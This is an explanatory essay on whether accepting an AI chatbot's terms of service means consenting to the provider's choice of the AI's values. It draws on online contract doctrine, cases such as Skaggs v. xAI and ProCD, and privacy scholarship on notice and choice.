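# Does accepting terms of service mean consenting to an AI's values?

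## What a user accepts, and four things it might mean

Companies that run AI chatbots ask users to accept terms of service. These terms are a standard-form contract, which the company drafts and offers to all users in the same wording. Users can accept or reject it but cannot negotiate. The companies also decide how their chatbots behave, including which requests the AI turns down and how it talks about politics, and people disagree about those decisions. Whether users' acceptance of the terms settles these disagreements depends on what they agreed to and in what sense they agreed. Contract law and moral and political philosophy both address that question, and their answers may differ.

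In September 2025 Austin Skaggs, who lives in California, opened an account with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. He later sued xAI over privacy, and the case at first depended on whether he had agreed to the company's terms, so a federal judge described the sign-up page in detail. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* summarises the judge's order. The page was black. Under a large white heading, "Create your account", four oval buttons let a visitor sign up through X, email, Apple or Google. Below them was a line for people who already had an account, and then empty space. At the bottom, a sentence in gray read, "By continuing, you agree to xAI's Terms of Service and Privacy Policy." The names of the two documents were links, but Skaggs did not have to open either or tick a box.

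The chat screen had a query box in its top third and, again at the very bottom, the words "By messaging Grok, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy." By xAI's argument, Skaggs agreed again each time he typed a question. Nothing in the description of either screen is about how Grok would answer him.

ChatGPT's homepage carried a similar sentence in 2026, according to *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article from the law firm FKKS. The sentence begins "By messaging ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, you agree to our Terms" and goes on to state that the user has read the privacy policy, whether or not they have.

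### Clickwrap, sign-in wrap and browsewrap

American courts sort online agreements by what the user does to accept them. The names for these categories come from shrink-wrapped software boxes, whose buyers accepted a licence by tearing the plastic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, gave a recent set of definitions in *Chabolla v. ClassPass, Inc* (2025), a dispute over a fitness subscription.

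In a **clickwrap**, the user accepts by a separate act, such as ticking a box or pressing "I agree". Eric Goldman's blog post *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* describes tenants who had to tick a box accepting the terms of ResidentPortal, an online service, before they could pay their rent through it. They did not have to open the terms. A stricter variety, which courts call scrollwrap, requires the user to scroll through the whole text before accepting.

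In a **sign-in wrap**, a notice on the screen states that signing up or continuing counts as agreement, and the user takes no separate step to accept. Both of Grok's screens work this way.

In a **browsewrap**, the terms sit behind a link, often in the footer, and are meant to bind anyone who visits the site. According to FKKS, most websites still rely on browsewrap because every other method adds some friction for visitors.

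Courts routinely enforce clickwraps and consistently decline to enforce browsewraps, while the enforceability of a sign-in wrap depends on the details of the screen. The categories can be hard to tell apart. Skaggs argued that Grok's chat screen was a browsewrap. The judge classified it as a sign-in wrap, because a visitor who sends no message has agreed to nothing, but found both of Grok's notices too inconspicuous to bind Skaggs. The lawyers at FKKS call ChatGPT's notice a variation on the sign-in wrap, but say it is so easy to miss that it may give users no more warning than a browsewrap would. Goldman (2025), in *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, considers the newest definitions slightly better than the older ones but would still scrap the whole taxonomy.

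Whether or not the taxonomy helps judges, it separates the cases by how much agreeing the user does. Ticking "I agree" has no purpose other than to agree. Somebody who presses "Sign up with Google" wants to get into the chatbot and would have clicked anyway, but the notice makes that click count as agreement too. Saying that users "click to accept" therefore slightly overstates what happens with Grok and ChatGPT, whose notices attach agreement to signing up or sending a message.

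In these cases, the law calls what the user does "assent", meaning outward conduct that it treats as agreement, whatever the person thought. Assent does have a small mental element. Under the California rule that the Ninth Circuit applied, people must intend the conduct and know, or have reason to know, that the other side may infer agreement from it. They need not have read the terms or like them.

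### Terms, usage policies and behaviour documents

Providers publish several documents about their chatbots, and arguments about what users accepted often run them together.

Terms of service are written for the user and govern the legal relationship between user and provider, including payment, liability and disputes. A usage policy is also written for the user, and governs what people may do with the AI. A behaviour document is written for the public and the people who build the AI, and sometimes for the AI as well. It governs how the AI should act.

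OpenAI has a contract, a usage policy and a document on model behaviour. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) are the contract, and they require users to comply with its usage policies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid people to use its services for many purposes, including real-money gambling, academic dishonesty and political campaigning. The behaviour document is the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) summarises it as covering how the models should handle conflicting instructions and sensitive topics, along with their default honesty, personality and style. Anthropic has the same three kinds of document. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract that includes its usage policy, and a separate constitution sets out how its model Claude should behave.

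A usage policy can apply to people who never saw the provider's own sign-up page. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to its products, including the customers of another business that has built Claude into its service. It is still a list of things that people must and must not do, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec sets no rules for users. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, while the usage policies set out how people should use it.

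The two sets of rules can also differ in practice, so a person can follow every rule in the contract and still be refused an answer. Anthropic tells users that its products may block certain outputs, and that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy.

The behaviour document is the natural place to look for an AI's values because it records value choices, which are the provider's decisions on contestable questions about how its AI should act. For example, OpenAI's usage policies don't stop an adult from asking for help with a tobacco company's business plan, but OpenAI still has to decide whether the AI simply writes the plan or first raises the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI chose to have the AI simply write the plan, and its published example treats a reply that stresses the need for ethical justification as a violation. Under the Spec, the model should also avoid abuse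 by default, but it should generally comply when a user asks it to "roast" them, that is, to insult them for fun. Another company could reasonably decide either case the other way.

OpenAI acknowledges that defining "helpful and safe" involves "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that a more intelligent model would not settle the definition. It leaves some of the choices to users, who can override the defaults, and fixes others as hard rules that nobody outside the company can change. Deciding which choices to leave to users is also a value choice. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to run up to three months ahead of what its models do, so a user who did agree to it would be agreeing to OpenAI's intentions as well as to how the models behave now.

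### The four claims

Someone who defends a chatbot's behaviour by saying that users accepted the terms could mean any of four things about such a user:

1. The terms legally bind the user.
2. The user has morally consented to the terms.
3. The user accepts the provider's right to set the AI's values.
4. The user endorses those values.

Consent here is an act by which a person changes what others may rightly do to them, or takes on an obligation. Endorsement is a judgement that a rule or value is good. The claims are easy to confuse because English uses "agree" for all of them, but an ordinary lease shows how they differ.

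A tenant takes her new lease for a plain renewal of last year's and signs it without reading the attached house rules, which now ban pets. A court may well hold her to the ban, since she signed and could have read it. But many people would judge that although the lease binds her, she didn't give the landlord moral permission to keep her from having a dog, because she never considered the subject. Others would reply that by signing without reading, she consented to whatever the papers contained. That reply is a substantive claim about what consent requires, and it doesn't follow from the lease being enforceable.

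Suppose the same tenant reads every page, has two other flats to choose from, and signs because she prefers this one. She has promised to keep no pets, and she would wrong the landlord by breaking that promise. But signing doesn't show that she thinks he is the right person to make the house rules. She may think the residents should make them together, and may say so when he announces next month that guests must leave by nine. Her position is weaker if the lease lets him add rules, because she has consented to that power too. Still, she may have put up with that clause to get the flat, and her signature can't bind her neighbours.

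Or she may accept his authority entirely, because she thinks the owner of a building should decide its house rules, and still find the pet rule silly. In sport, a player can similarly accept that the referee decides while being sure that the referee decided wrongly.

In one respect, the lease analogy makes it look easier than it is to infer that a user accepts an AI's values. House rules tell the tenant what *she* may do, so they correspond to a usage policy. A behaviour document would correspond to the landlord's instructions to the doorman, such as whom to let in late, whether to comment on a tenant's visitors, and which errands to refuse. Those instructions affect her daily life in the building at least as much as the pet rule does, but they are not in the lease, so a tenant who has read and freely accepted all the house rules may never have seen them. Her signature would show that she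 accepts the doorman's manners only with a further premise, perhaps that by moving in she accepted the building's service as it was.

The claims are also less strictly ordered than their numbering suggests. A subtenant who signed nothing and isn't bound by the lease might be allergic to dogs and think the pet rule is excellent. Skaggs used Grok repeatedly through 2025 and 2026, including for questions about his finances and health, but the terms that xAI invoked against him turned out not to bind him. A user can therefore use a product regularly, or even be enthusiastic about it, without being bound by a contract, and can be bound by one without being enthusiastic.

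### Two senses of legitimacy

These claims attract interest largely because they bear on whether an AI company's power to choose its AI's values is legitimate. A company has normative legitimacy if it has a right to decide, and sociological legitimacy if the people affected believe it has that right. Suppose tenants pay rent to a con artist because they believe he owns their building, and take the real owner for an impostor. The con artist then has only sociological legitimacy, and the owner has only normative legitimacy.

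Moral consent bears on normative legitimacy, since one familiar way to gain a right over people is for them to grant it. But consent gives the provider only the rights that users grant, so consent to a payment clause or a ban on gambling doesn't give it the right to decide how the AI talks about tobacco. Acceptance of the provider's right bears on sociological legitimacy, which consists of a widely shared belief in that right. Some may think the belief also helps to create the right, but that takes an argument, since the trickster's tenants believe he has a right that he lacks.

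The other two claims bear on legitimacy only indirectly. An enforceable contract settles what the parties legally owe each other, and a court can enforce it without asking who should choose an AI's values. Endorsement concerns the values themselves, and a user can like every answer a chatbot gives while thinking that no private company should make such choices for so many people. A provider also cannot measure its sociological legitimacy by counting accounts, because users can press "Continue" under a notice about the terms without believing that the provider has the right to decide.

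People who think acceptance binds users and authorises the provider grant three of the four claims, all except endorsement. People who think unread, take-it-or-leave-it consent is not consent grant at most one, that the terms may be legally binding. People who think even valid agreement is not endorsement can grant that the user has entered a contract and consented, while denying that doing so means approving the AI's values or conceding the provider's right to choose them.

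## The view that acceptance binds users and authorises the provider

People who hold this view rarely assume that users read the terms. They argue that users can agree to terms without reading them, or that something other than each user checking the terms keeps them acceptable. Most of the arguments come from American lawyers writing about insurance, cruise tickets and boxed software, and some are older than the web, so applying any of them to chatbots requires further argument.

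### Why courts look at conduct

In 1952 A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he would sell his farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000. He later insisted he had been joking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) Virginia's highest court made him sell, because Lucy had good reason to take him seriously, whatever Zehmer privately meant.

Lawyers call the principle the objective theory of contract. According to Classcaster's *Contract Formation*, a teaching text, older courts used legal fictions to protect people who reasonably believed that someone had made a binding commitment to them, while modern courts ask directly what each side outwardly showed. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, included the theory in its Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law for courts. The legal meaning of "assent" follows from this theory.

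If private thoughts decided whether someone had agreed to a contract, anyone who regretted a bargain could claim never to have meant it. The other side could not check this, so it could not safely act on any agreement. Customers would lose as well as companies, because they can now rely on a refund promise in a company's terms without proving that anybody at the company had it in mind.

The "duty to read" follows from the same reasoning. It means that people who sign or click can't escape the terms later by saying they didn't read them, though despite the name, nobody has to read anything. *Defending Form Contract Consent* states the strongest form of the doctrine, in which consumers consent fully to all the terms when they sign or click. A rule that excused non-readers would also have the odd effect of leaving people who read the form carefully owing more than people who didn't.

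Still, the objective theory protects only reasonable reliance, which makes it harder to apply to mass-market forms. Lucy could reasonably think that Zehmer had agreed to sell a particular farm at a particular price. A chatbot company that signs up millions of people knows that most of them haven't read the terms. It can infer that they have agreed to something, but it is less clear what they have agreed to.

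### Llewellyn's blanket assent

Courts have largely followed the answer given by Karl Llewellyn, a legal scholar who helped draft the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law. He conceded that buyers do not assent to individual boilerplate clauses. In a passage quoted by Hillman and Rachlinski in *Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002), he wrote that buyers specifically assent to the few terms they bargained over and to the broad type of transaction. Beyond that, they give "a blanket assent (not a specific assent) to any not unreasonable or indecent terms". This blanket assent does not cover terms that defeat what the parties bargained over.

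On this account, a subscriber to a paid chatbot has specifically agreed to pay perhaps $20 a month for a general-purpose assistant. Her blanket assent covers ordinary clauses about late payment or which state's law applies, but not a clause allowing the company to take her money and run the assistant only on Sundays.

Llewellyn gave companies this much freedom because he thought they generally compete to offer reasonable goods and know better than judges which terms suit their trade. He also expected some to abuse it, and wanted courts to be able to strike out the bad clauses. Hillman and Rachlinski describe the doctrines courts use for this. Judges can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" term, roughly one that is oppressive and that the company slipped past the customer. They can drop a term if the company had reason to believe the customer would not have signed had he known about it.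 In insurance cases especially, they may honour what a customer reasonably expected, even if he could have learned otherwise from a painstaking reading of the policy.

One New York court, for example, struck down a clause in the computer maker Gateway's terms that sent customers' complaints to private arbitration instead of court. The clause made customers pay a $4,000 fee in advance, and even those who won could recover only half of it. Hillman and Rachlinski think the same doctrines work for online contracts, because the web has changed companies' methods much more than their incentives.

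Blanket assent is a presumption, however, and judges can have practical reasons for presuming something that isn't true. Showing that users actually consent therefore requires a further argument.

### Barnett on agreeing to unread terms

In *Consenting to Form Contracts*, Georgetown law professor Randy Barnett (2002) traces much of the hostility to form contracts to the idea that a contract is a promise. It is hard to see how people could promise to do something they have never heard of. Barnett instead bases contract on consent, which he defines as a "manifested intention to be legally bound". A person can show that intention without knowing what every term requires.

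Suppose a woman joins a rowing club and signs a card agreeing to follow its rules, one of which is to store the oars blade-up. She has never thought about how to store oars, but she knows that the club has rules she hasn't read, and she would say that she agreed to follow them. Nobody tricked her or kept the rule book from her. If consent means intending to be bound, she has consented to the rule about oars.

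On this theory, too, consent depends on the intention a person shows. In earlier work Barnett argued that consent theory explains why courts generally take this objective approach and why they sometimes depart from it. He accepts that judges may scrutinise some form terms in ways that would be inappropriate for a negotiated contract, but he defends two decisions that many scholars dislike. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* the US Supreme Court held passengers to a clause on a cruise ticket that fixed where they could sue, and in *Hill v. Gateway 2000* a federal appeals court held computer buyers to terms that came in the box.

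In *What We Consent to When We Consent to Form Contracts*, Ching asks whether there is any limit to what people can consent to in this way. Ching answers that by accepting a form, consumers consent to pay the market price, which is a far narrower view than Barnett's.

*Are You Bound by a Form You Didn't Read*, a talk published by the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, suggests a different limit. The speaker treats signing an unread form as taking a risk. A homeowner refinancing a house judges a nasty surprise too unlikely to justify reading all the documents. That is sensible only if the documents mostly contain what an ordinary person would expect. So a company that repeats the same deal thousands of times, and can afford lawyers to draft it, should stick to unsurprising terms and point out any exceptions. Car-rental agents, for example, make sure a customer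 knows who pays for damage to the car.

By that standard, someone who accepts a chatbot's terms unread may well have consented to a clause that lets the company block some answers, since anyone who has used chatbots for a while has probably seen one refuse a request. A clause that let the company secretly favour advertisers in the chatbot's answers would surprise users, so the company would have to point it out.

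### Easterbrook's reasoning in ProCD

The best-known judicial defence of unread terms is *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a dispute over telephone listings. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold on discs for about $150 to the general public and for more to businesses. Each consumer box carried a notice that the software was subject to restrictions in an enclosed licence. The licence, which appeared on the screen whenever the software ran, allowed only non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a box in Wisconsin in 1994, ignored the licence and resold the listings online for less than ProCD charged businesses. The trial judge sided with him, reasoning that nobody can agree to hidden terms.

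Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. He reasoned that one term Zeidenberg had agreed to by buying the box was that a licence applied. Sellers may also decide what counts as accepting their offer. ProCD had proposed that buyers accept by using the software after having a chance to read the licence, and Zeidenberg did so. He could not get past the licence screen without indicating acceptance, and he could have returned the package for a refund.

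Easterbrook then considered which other terms would fail if buyers were bound only by those they saw before paying. Insurers send out the policy after taking the first premium. Concert tickets have conditions on the back. A radio's warranty usually comes inside the box. By Zeidenberg's logic the warranty would be irrelevant, but no state that Easterbrook knew of disregarded such warranties. The alternatives seemed worse to him. Sellers could print everything on the box in microscopic type, or theatres could make every concertgoer sign a no-recording promise before buying a ticket, which would lengthen queues and end telephone sales.

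Easterbrook's boldest step was to treat the terms as part of the product. No court would order ProCD to include 3,100 directories instead of 3,000, or to charge $100 instead of $150, however much buyers might like that. Easterbrook saw no better reason to let buyers choose among the terms, and he relied on competition to protect them. The restriction on business use also kept the price down. If ProCD couldn't stop businesses from using the consumer version, it would have to charge everybody more. A consumer who valued the discs at $200, and so gained $50 by buying them at $150, might then not buy them.

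The comparison arguably fits a chatbot's behaviour better than it fits a licence. The way an AI answers a question about tobacco is part of what the user came for, and she can find out by asking. If buyers accept the licence along with the phone books, users presumably accept the AI's behaviour along with its speed and price. But a provider can change that behaviour overnight, whereas Zeidenberg's discs stayed as they were when he bought them, so trying a chatbot is limited evidence of what a user has accepted a few days later.

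### How a few careful readers could protect everyone

One objection to Easterbrook's trust in competition is that companies have little reason to compete over terms that customers ignore. But the lawyer Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde had already argued in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979) that it is enough for some customers to pay attention. They point out that a company selling to a mass market usually can't tell careful shoppers from careless ones, and that drafting separate contracts for them would often cost too much. If it wants the careful shoppers' business, it has to offer everyone the same good terms.

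Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers who each bring in $8 of profit a month, or $8,000 in total. Its lawyers propose a clause that customers would dislike but that would earn an extra $1 a month per subscriber. If 50 people read the clause and leave for a rival, the remaining 950 bring in $9 each, or $8,550, and the company gains. If 150 leave, the remaining 850 bring in only $7,650, and the company is worse off than without the clause. It breaks even when about 111 leave, so a little over 11 per cent of subscribers can protect the other 89 per cent, who never noticed the clause. Deterring a more profitable clause takes more readers. If it earned an extra $8 per subscriber, half of them would have to leave.

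Schwartz and Wilde calculated a similar threshold for prices, using clothes dryers as an example. Each dryer costs the shop $200, the competitive price is $400, and customers would pay up to $500 if they knew of nothing cheaper. A shop that raises its price to $500 makes $300 on each dryer instead of $200, but keeps only the customers who visit no other shop. It needs two-thirds of its old sales to earn what it earned before, so no shop gains by charging more once a third of customers compare prices. One survey they cite found that 35 per cent of people buying major appliances had visited two or more shops.

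They were more cautious about contract terms. Reading a contract takes more effort than reading a price tag, and bargain hunters may lack the skill or patience for it. If every firm hides a costly clause in the fine print, shoppers can drive the advertised price down to the competitive level and still pay more overall.

The argument also depends on careful shoppers wanting roughly what everyone else wants. Schwartz and Wilde thought this was a safe assumption for ordinary terms, because they knew of no reason to think that people who search have very different preferences from people who don't. It is much less safe for an AI's values, because users disagree about matters such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, whereas hardly anyone wants a $4,000 arbitration fee. If the few people who study behaviour documents before choosing a chatbot are mostly political activists, companies that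 compete for them will give everyone else the values that activists like.

### Easy assent and later review

*Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* (2024), the American Law Institute's newest summary of this area of law, starts from the premise that reading the terms is neither rational nor feasible for most consumers. Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, who drafted it, write in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025) that compulsory disclosure "does not work".

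A Restatement is supposed to reflect what courts do, however, and courts enforce unread terms. The drafters surveyed the case law and found that a large and growing majority of courts accepted terms that arrive in the box, as in *ProCD*, although law schools were still teaching that the courts were split. Section 2 therefore makes terms easy to adopt. A company must give customers reasonable notice of the terms and a chance to review them, but nobody needs to show that the customers read them. The company can even supply the terms after the purchase, if it warns buyers beforehand that terms are coming and that they can cancel to reject them.

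The protection comes later, when a customer challenges a term in court. Judges usually call a term unconscionable only if it is unfair in itself and there was also a flaw in how the parties came to agree, known as procedural unconscionability. Ample notice can make that flaw hard to prove. Under the Restatement, judges presume the flaw for standard terms, because most of these terms don't affect anyone's decision to buy, so competition doesn't restrain them. Bar-Gill and colleagues give the example of a gym. Customers who take a cheap long-term membership generally understand that they will pay a penalty for leaving early, so the presumption gives way for that term, but it holds for the arbitration clause, which they rarely think about.

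In Section 7, the drafters class it as deception when a company makes a promise in an advertisement and withdraws it in the fine print. By that logic, a firm that advertised its chatbot as politically neutral would struggle to rely on a clause disclaiming neutrality.

Berman (2020), in *A Critique of Consumer Advocacy Against the Restatement of the Law*, recounts that the drafters called an earlier version of this arrangement a "grand bargain", in which contracts would no longer require consumers' meaningful assent and consumers would get stronger remedies in return. Consumer advocates protested that the remedies were too weak, and the Institute shelved the 2019 draft. Its members approved a revised text in 2022. Patricia McCoy, a law professor who advised on the project, doubts in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025) that consumers will gain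 much even from the final version. She notes that most consumers can't afford to sue, that many have signed away the right to join a class action, and that courts have been reluctant to find terms unconscionable.

### Beetham and public acts of consent

In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham set three conditions for power to be legitimate. The powerful must gain and use their power according to rules. Beliefs shared by the powerful and the people subject to them must justify those rules. And the people subject to that power must show their consent through actions such as swearing allegiance, voting in an election or making an agreement with the more powerful party.

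Beetham thought that such actions help to legitimate power in two ways. They commit the people who take them, even those acting purely out of self-interest. They also publicly acknowledge the powerful party's position, and that party can point to this when outsiders question its right to rule.

A provider could draw on this view, because accepting terms of service is an agreement with a more powerful party. Since motives don't matter, a user may commit herself even if she clicks only to get at the chatbot. It is harder to show that her acceptance is public. A soldier taking an oath performs a recognised ceremony in front of witnesses, whereas a user pressing "Continue" is usually alone with a phone. The number of users might make up for that, because a company can tell regulators that millions of people have accepted its terms.

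But those millions are good evidence of consent to the company's power only if people generally understand the click that way. Voters know that an election decides who governs, but the notice on Grok's sign-up page mentioned terms of service and a privacy policy, and somebody who saw it could easily see the click as similar to buying a train ticket. A provider that wanted an act of consent in Beetham's sense could ask users openly whether they accept its right to decide how the AI handles contested subjects. Their answers would be far better evidence but would still satisfy only one of his three conditions.

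### What the arguments prove about the four claims

All the contract arguments support the first claim, that the terms legally bind the user, provided she had fair notice and the terms aren't outrageous.

People who favour enforcement disagree about the second claim, that the user morally consents. Barnett argues that the user has truly consented. Llewellyn wrote that for any specific boilerplate clause there is "no assent at all", and the new Restatement relies on courts to remove bad terms whether or not anyone consented to them. Nathan Oman goes further in *Reconsidering Contractual Consent*, defending boilerplate while arguing that voluntary consent plays "at best a secondary role" in justifying contract law, which he sees as part of an evolving search for ways to organise markets. Since people can have such different reasons for enforcing a contract, its enforceability is poor evidence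 that the user morally consented. The claim of moral consent depends largely on whether Barnett is right that intending to be bound is enough.

If Barnett is right, there is a way to argue for the third claim, because people can knowingly agree to let somebody else decide things later. On his theory, someone who accepted Anthropic's policy without reading it has consented to the company's power to block outputs, and cannot complain that a block wrongs her. But like a tenant whose lease lets the landlord add rules, she may only have put up with that power.

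The idea that terms are part of the product seems to be a stronger basis for the provider's right to set its AI's values, but it makes the click unnecessary. ProCD was free to choose how many directories to include before Zeidenberg bought its product. Likewise, if providers may set their AI's values because the AI is their product, they may do so whether or not anyone accepts the terms. People who doubt that right often object that a chatbot influences many people, including some who never signed up, such as pupils whose teacher plans lessons with it. A user can't accept the terms on behalf of people who never signed up. Easterbrook himself observed that contracts generally affect only the parties, and that a stranger who found ProCD's disc in the street would not be subject to the licence.

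None of these arguments shows that users endorse an AI's values. Easterbrook assumed that buyers would welcome a better deal than the one they accepted, and held them even to terms that turn out to be disadvantageous. The argument from competition comes closest to supporting the fourth claim, because a user who compares three chatbots and picks one has at least shown a preference. But she chose a bundle of price, speed, skill and values, and may have picked it for its coding ability despite disliking its politics.

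## The view that unread, take-it-or-leave-it consent is not consent

Under Barnett's theory, a woman who joins a rowing club consents to rules she has never read. Many scholars of privacy law do not accept that people who click past a website's terms consent to them in the same way. American regulators have relied on such clicks to protect personal data since the late 1990s, so these scholars have had many cases to study. Their criticism is about data, so applying it to a chatbot's values requires a further argument.

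### Where notice and choice came from

American privacy law still follows principles that a committee advising the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set out in 1973, when it considered the growing use of computerised records. The committee wanted organisations to be open about their databases and guard against misuse. It also wanted people to be told about records kept on them, and to be able to correct those records and veto new uses of their data. The law professor Daniel Solove (2013) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that the laws built on these principles rely too heavily on consent, because they let companies do almost anything with personal data as long as people agree.

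In the late 1990s many websites began voluntarily posting privacy notices, encouraged by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices online privacy. In a 1998 report to Congress, the FTC explained that a site could give notice by posting a description of its practices, and that "choice easily can be exercised by simply clicking a box". The FTC also began to pursue companies that broke the promises in their notices, treating this as deception. Lawyers call this model "notice and choice". Under it, a practice is acceptable as long as the company tells people about it and lets them decline. Sloan and Warner (2014), in *Beyond Notice and Choice*, describe the choice as an act that signifies acceptance, typically clicking "I agree" or simply using the site. These are the ways users accept clickwrap and browsewrap terms, respectively.

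Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, gives two reasons for the model's appeal to regulators. Many people define privacy as control over information about oneself, and a person who can say yes or no seems to have that control. The model also suits a free market, in which personal data is part of the price of a service and buyers decide whether the price is right. Calo (2012), in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, adds that officials found notice cheaper and easier to enforce than limits on data, feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation, and knew that people want different amounts of privacy. Customers were supposed to read the policies, compare them and reward the better companies. Schwartz and Wilde had described the same mechanism for prices, but trusted it less for contract terms.

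The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires more. Consent must be an affirmative act that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", so a box the company has already ticked doesn't count. Most US privacy law still accepts notice and choice. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, counts about a dozen states that had passed consumer privacy laws by 2023, all built mainly on notices and a right to opt out. But Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, writes that privacy scholars are abandoning the notice-and-choice model "in droves".

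### Understanding, scale and harms that add up

Solove calls a system that leaves people to protect their own data "privacy self-management". He compares someone attempting it to the man in Franz Kafka's "Before the Law", who faces one doorkeeper after another, each more powerful than the last. Most people don't read privacy notices, most who read them don't understand them, and those who understand them usually lack the expertise to judge the risks. Even people with that expertise have biases, such as preferring a small benefit now to avoiding a larger loss later. In 2024 Solove wrote that after more than twenty-five years of studying privacy, he did not know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell.

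Someone with perfect knowledge and judgement still wouldn't have time to read every policy. Solove compares her to a student whose five or six teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening, which together is more than the student can finish. Similarly, even if every company wrote a short, clear policy, the total would be unmanageable, because the average American visits about a hundred websites a month. Other companies hold data about people who have never heard of them.

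Harms from data are also hard to judge because they add up. Facts that are harmless alone can reveal something private when combined. Solove imagines a person who gives away 50,000 harmless facts over ten years. She then reveals one more that seems just as harmless, but a new algorithm combines it with some of the old ones and infers something damaging. She could not have weighed that risk earlier because the algorithm didn't exist when she gave away most of the facts. Many privacy harms are also small. Solove likens them to bee stings, which are trivial singly but can kill by the thousand, and the law asks people to decide about them one at a time. He therefore wants the law to pay more attention to what companies later do with data.

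Barnett responds to the problems of understanding and scale with the example of a rowing-club member. She didn't read the rules either, and might have joined ten clubs that week, but she knowingly agreed to follow them. The example helps less with harms that add up. The member could have looked up the rule about oars, and she knew that all the rules would be about rowing. Solove's imaginary customer couldn't have learned from any amount of reading what she was agreeing to, and what she agreed to wasn't limited to one part of her life.

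### What a short notice leaves out

People who want to fix notice and choice often propose shorter notices. Nissenbaum, then a professor at New York University, called this futile and used targeted advertising to explain why. A full account of where a website sends its visitors' data, and what each recipient does with it, would be so complicated that only a handful of experts could put it together, and it would soon be out of date. A summary in the style of a nutrition label would be easy to read, but it would leave out details a visitor needs to decide, including which partners receive the data and what they have promised to do with it. Nissenbaum calls this conflict between completeness and readability the transparency paradox.

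Yet patients sign consent forms for operations they barely understand, and few people call that a sham. Nissenbaum replies that trust, rather than the form, makes surgery acceptable. Patients trust doctors' long training, licensing boards and professional codes, and a health system with an interest in their well-being. Online, the agreement itself has to "carry the entire weight of expectation".

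Nissenbaum's reply narrows her disagreement with Barnett. Both accept that people can agree to things they don't understand, but she asks what protects them when they do. She allows that online consent may be the best approach available while better safeguards develop, and she doesn't propose scrapping it at once. She looks for those safeguards in the norms of ordinary life. For example, patients accept that a doctor may share their records with a specialist, but they would be shocked to learn that the doctor had sold the records to a marketing company.

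### Unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent

Richards and Hartzog, in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), complain that people lack a common vocabulary for what goes wrong with online consent. They distinguish unwitting, coerced and incapacitated consent. Somebody who sends Grok a message without noticing the gray sentence at the bottom of the screen consents unwittingly, if at all. An employee who accepts a chatbot's terms because her boss requires her to use it is closer to coerced consent, and a nine-year-old who presses "Continue" lacks the capacity to consent. These problems need different remedies. A larger notice might help the person who missed the gray sentence, but it wouldn't help the employee, who has no alternative.

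Richards and Hartzog also say that digital consent is most trustworthy when people rarely have to give it, can vividly imagine the possible harm, and have good reason to take the choice seriously. Opening a chatbot account meets the first condition reasonably well, since most people probably use only a few chatbots. But the effect of a year of slightly slanted answers on your opinions is much harder to picture than a stranger reading your messages, and a user who wants help with a cover letter has little reason to try.

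Richards and Hartzog use the same analysis to explain the "privacy paradox", the gap between how much people say they value privacy and how readily they give it up. They argue that consumers aren't hypocrites, because powerful companies can nudge and manipulate them into acting against their own interests. If they are right, this is another reason a provider can't measure its sociological legitimacy by counting accounts.

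### Rights that disappear in the fine print

Margaret Jane Radin's *Boilerplate* (2013) also criticizes the public effects of take-it-or-leave-it forms. As Solove relates, she argues that these forms often make people give up their right to sue, send them to arbitration, bar them from class actions, or require disputes to be heard somewhere inconvenient. In her phrase, firms "construct their own legal universe". The state guarantees these rights to everybody, but a company can remove them for all its customers by adding a paragraph to its form.

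Radin also warns that arbitration clauses have a cumulative effect. Courts develop the common law by deciding cases that later courts can follow. If enough consumer disputes go to secret arbitration instead, consumers will in practice no longer have a body of precedent to rely on. So even a customer who read the arbitration clause and didn't mind it would be helping to deprive other people of precedent they need.

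This objection is hard for Barnett to answer because it doesn't depend on whether the customer really consented. It is also hard to apply to an AI's values. Radin objects to terms that take away legal rights, and a chatbot that declines to insult its user takes away no right that a legislature gave him. But the objection to a private company setting rules for millions of people through a standard form still applies, and it would apply even if every user had read the terms.

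### Weak consent and the needs of commerce

Solove doesn't think the law should treat online consent as void, even if most of it is defective. Some people happily trade their data for discounts, and a government that overrode every imperfect choice would have to decide nearly every use of data itself. He doesn't think stricter consent works either. People who click "accept" on a European cookie banner mostly want the banner to go away, and the company gets a record of their consent that may embolden it to do more with the data.

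*Murky Consent* proposes a status between consent and its absence. Solove takes from the philosopher Heidi Hurd the idea that consent works "moral magic", as when it turns a trespass into a dinner party, and describes his own version as consent without magic. Murky consent would give a company only a weak licence, which people could revoke and regulators could declare invalid. The company would have to obtain consent without trickery, and by stricter methods where the risks were greater. It could not use people's data in ways they wouldn't reasonably expect, put its own interests ahead of theirs, or expose them or society to unreasonable risk. For instance, a company could not get permission to train an AI on its customers' data just by adding a sentence to its privacy notice if customers had no reason to expect that use.

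In *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, Kang and McCosker (2026) examined the terms of 13 major platforms and found no explicit commitment to an interface that would let users accept some practices and refuse others, or withdraw consent later.

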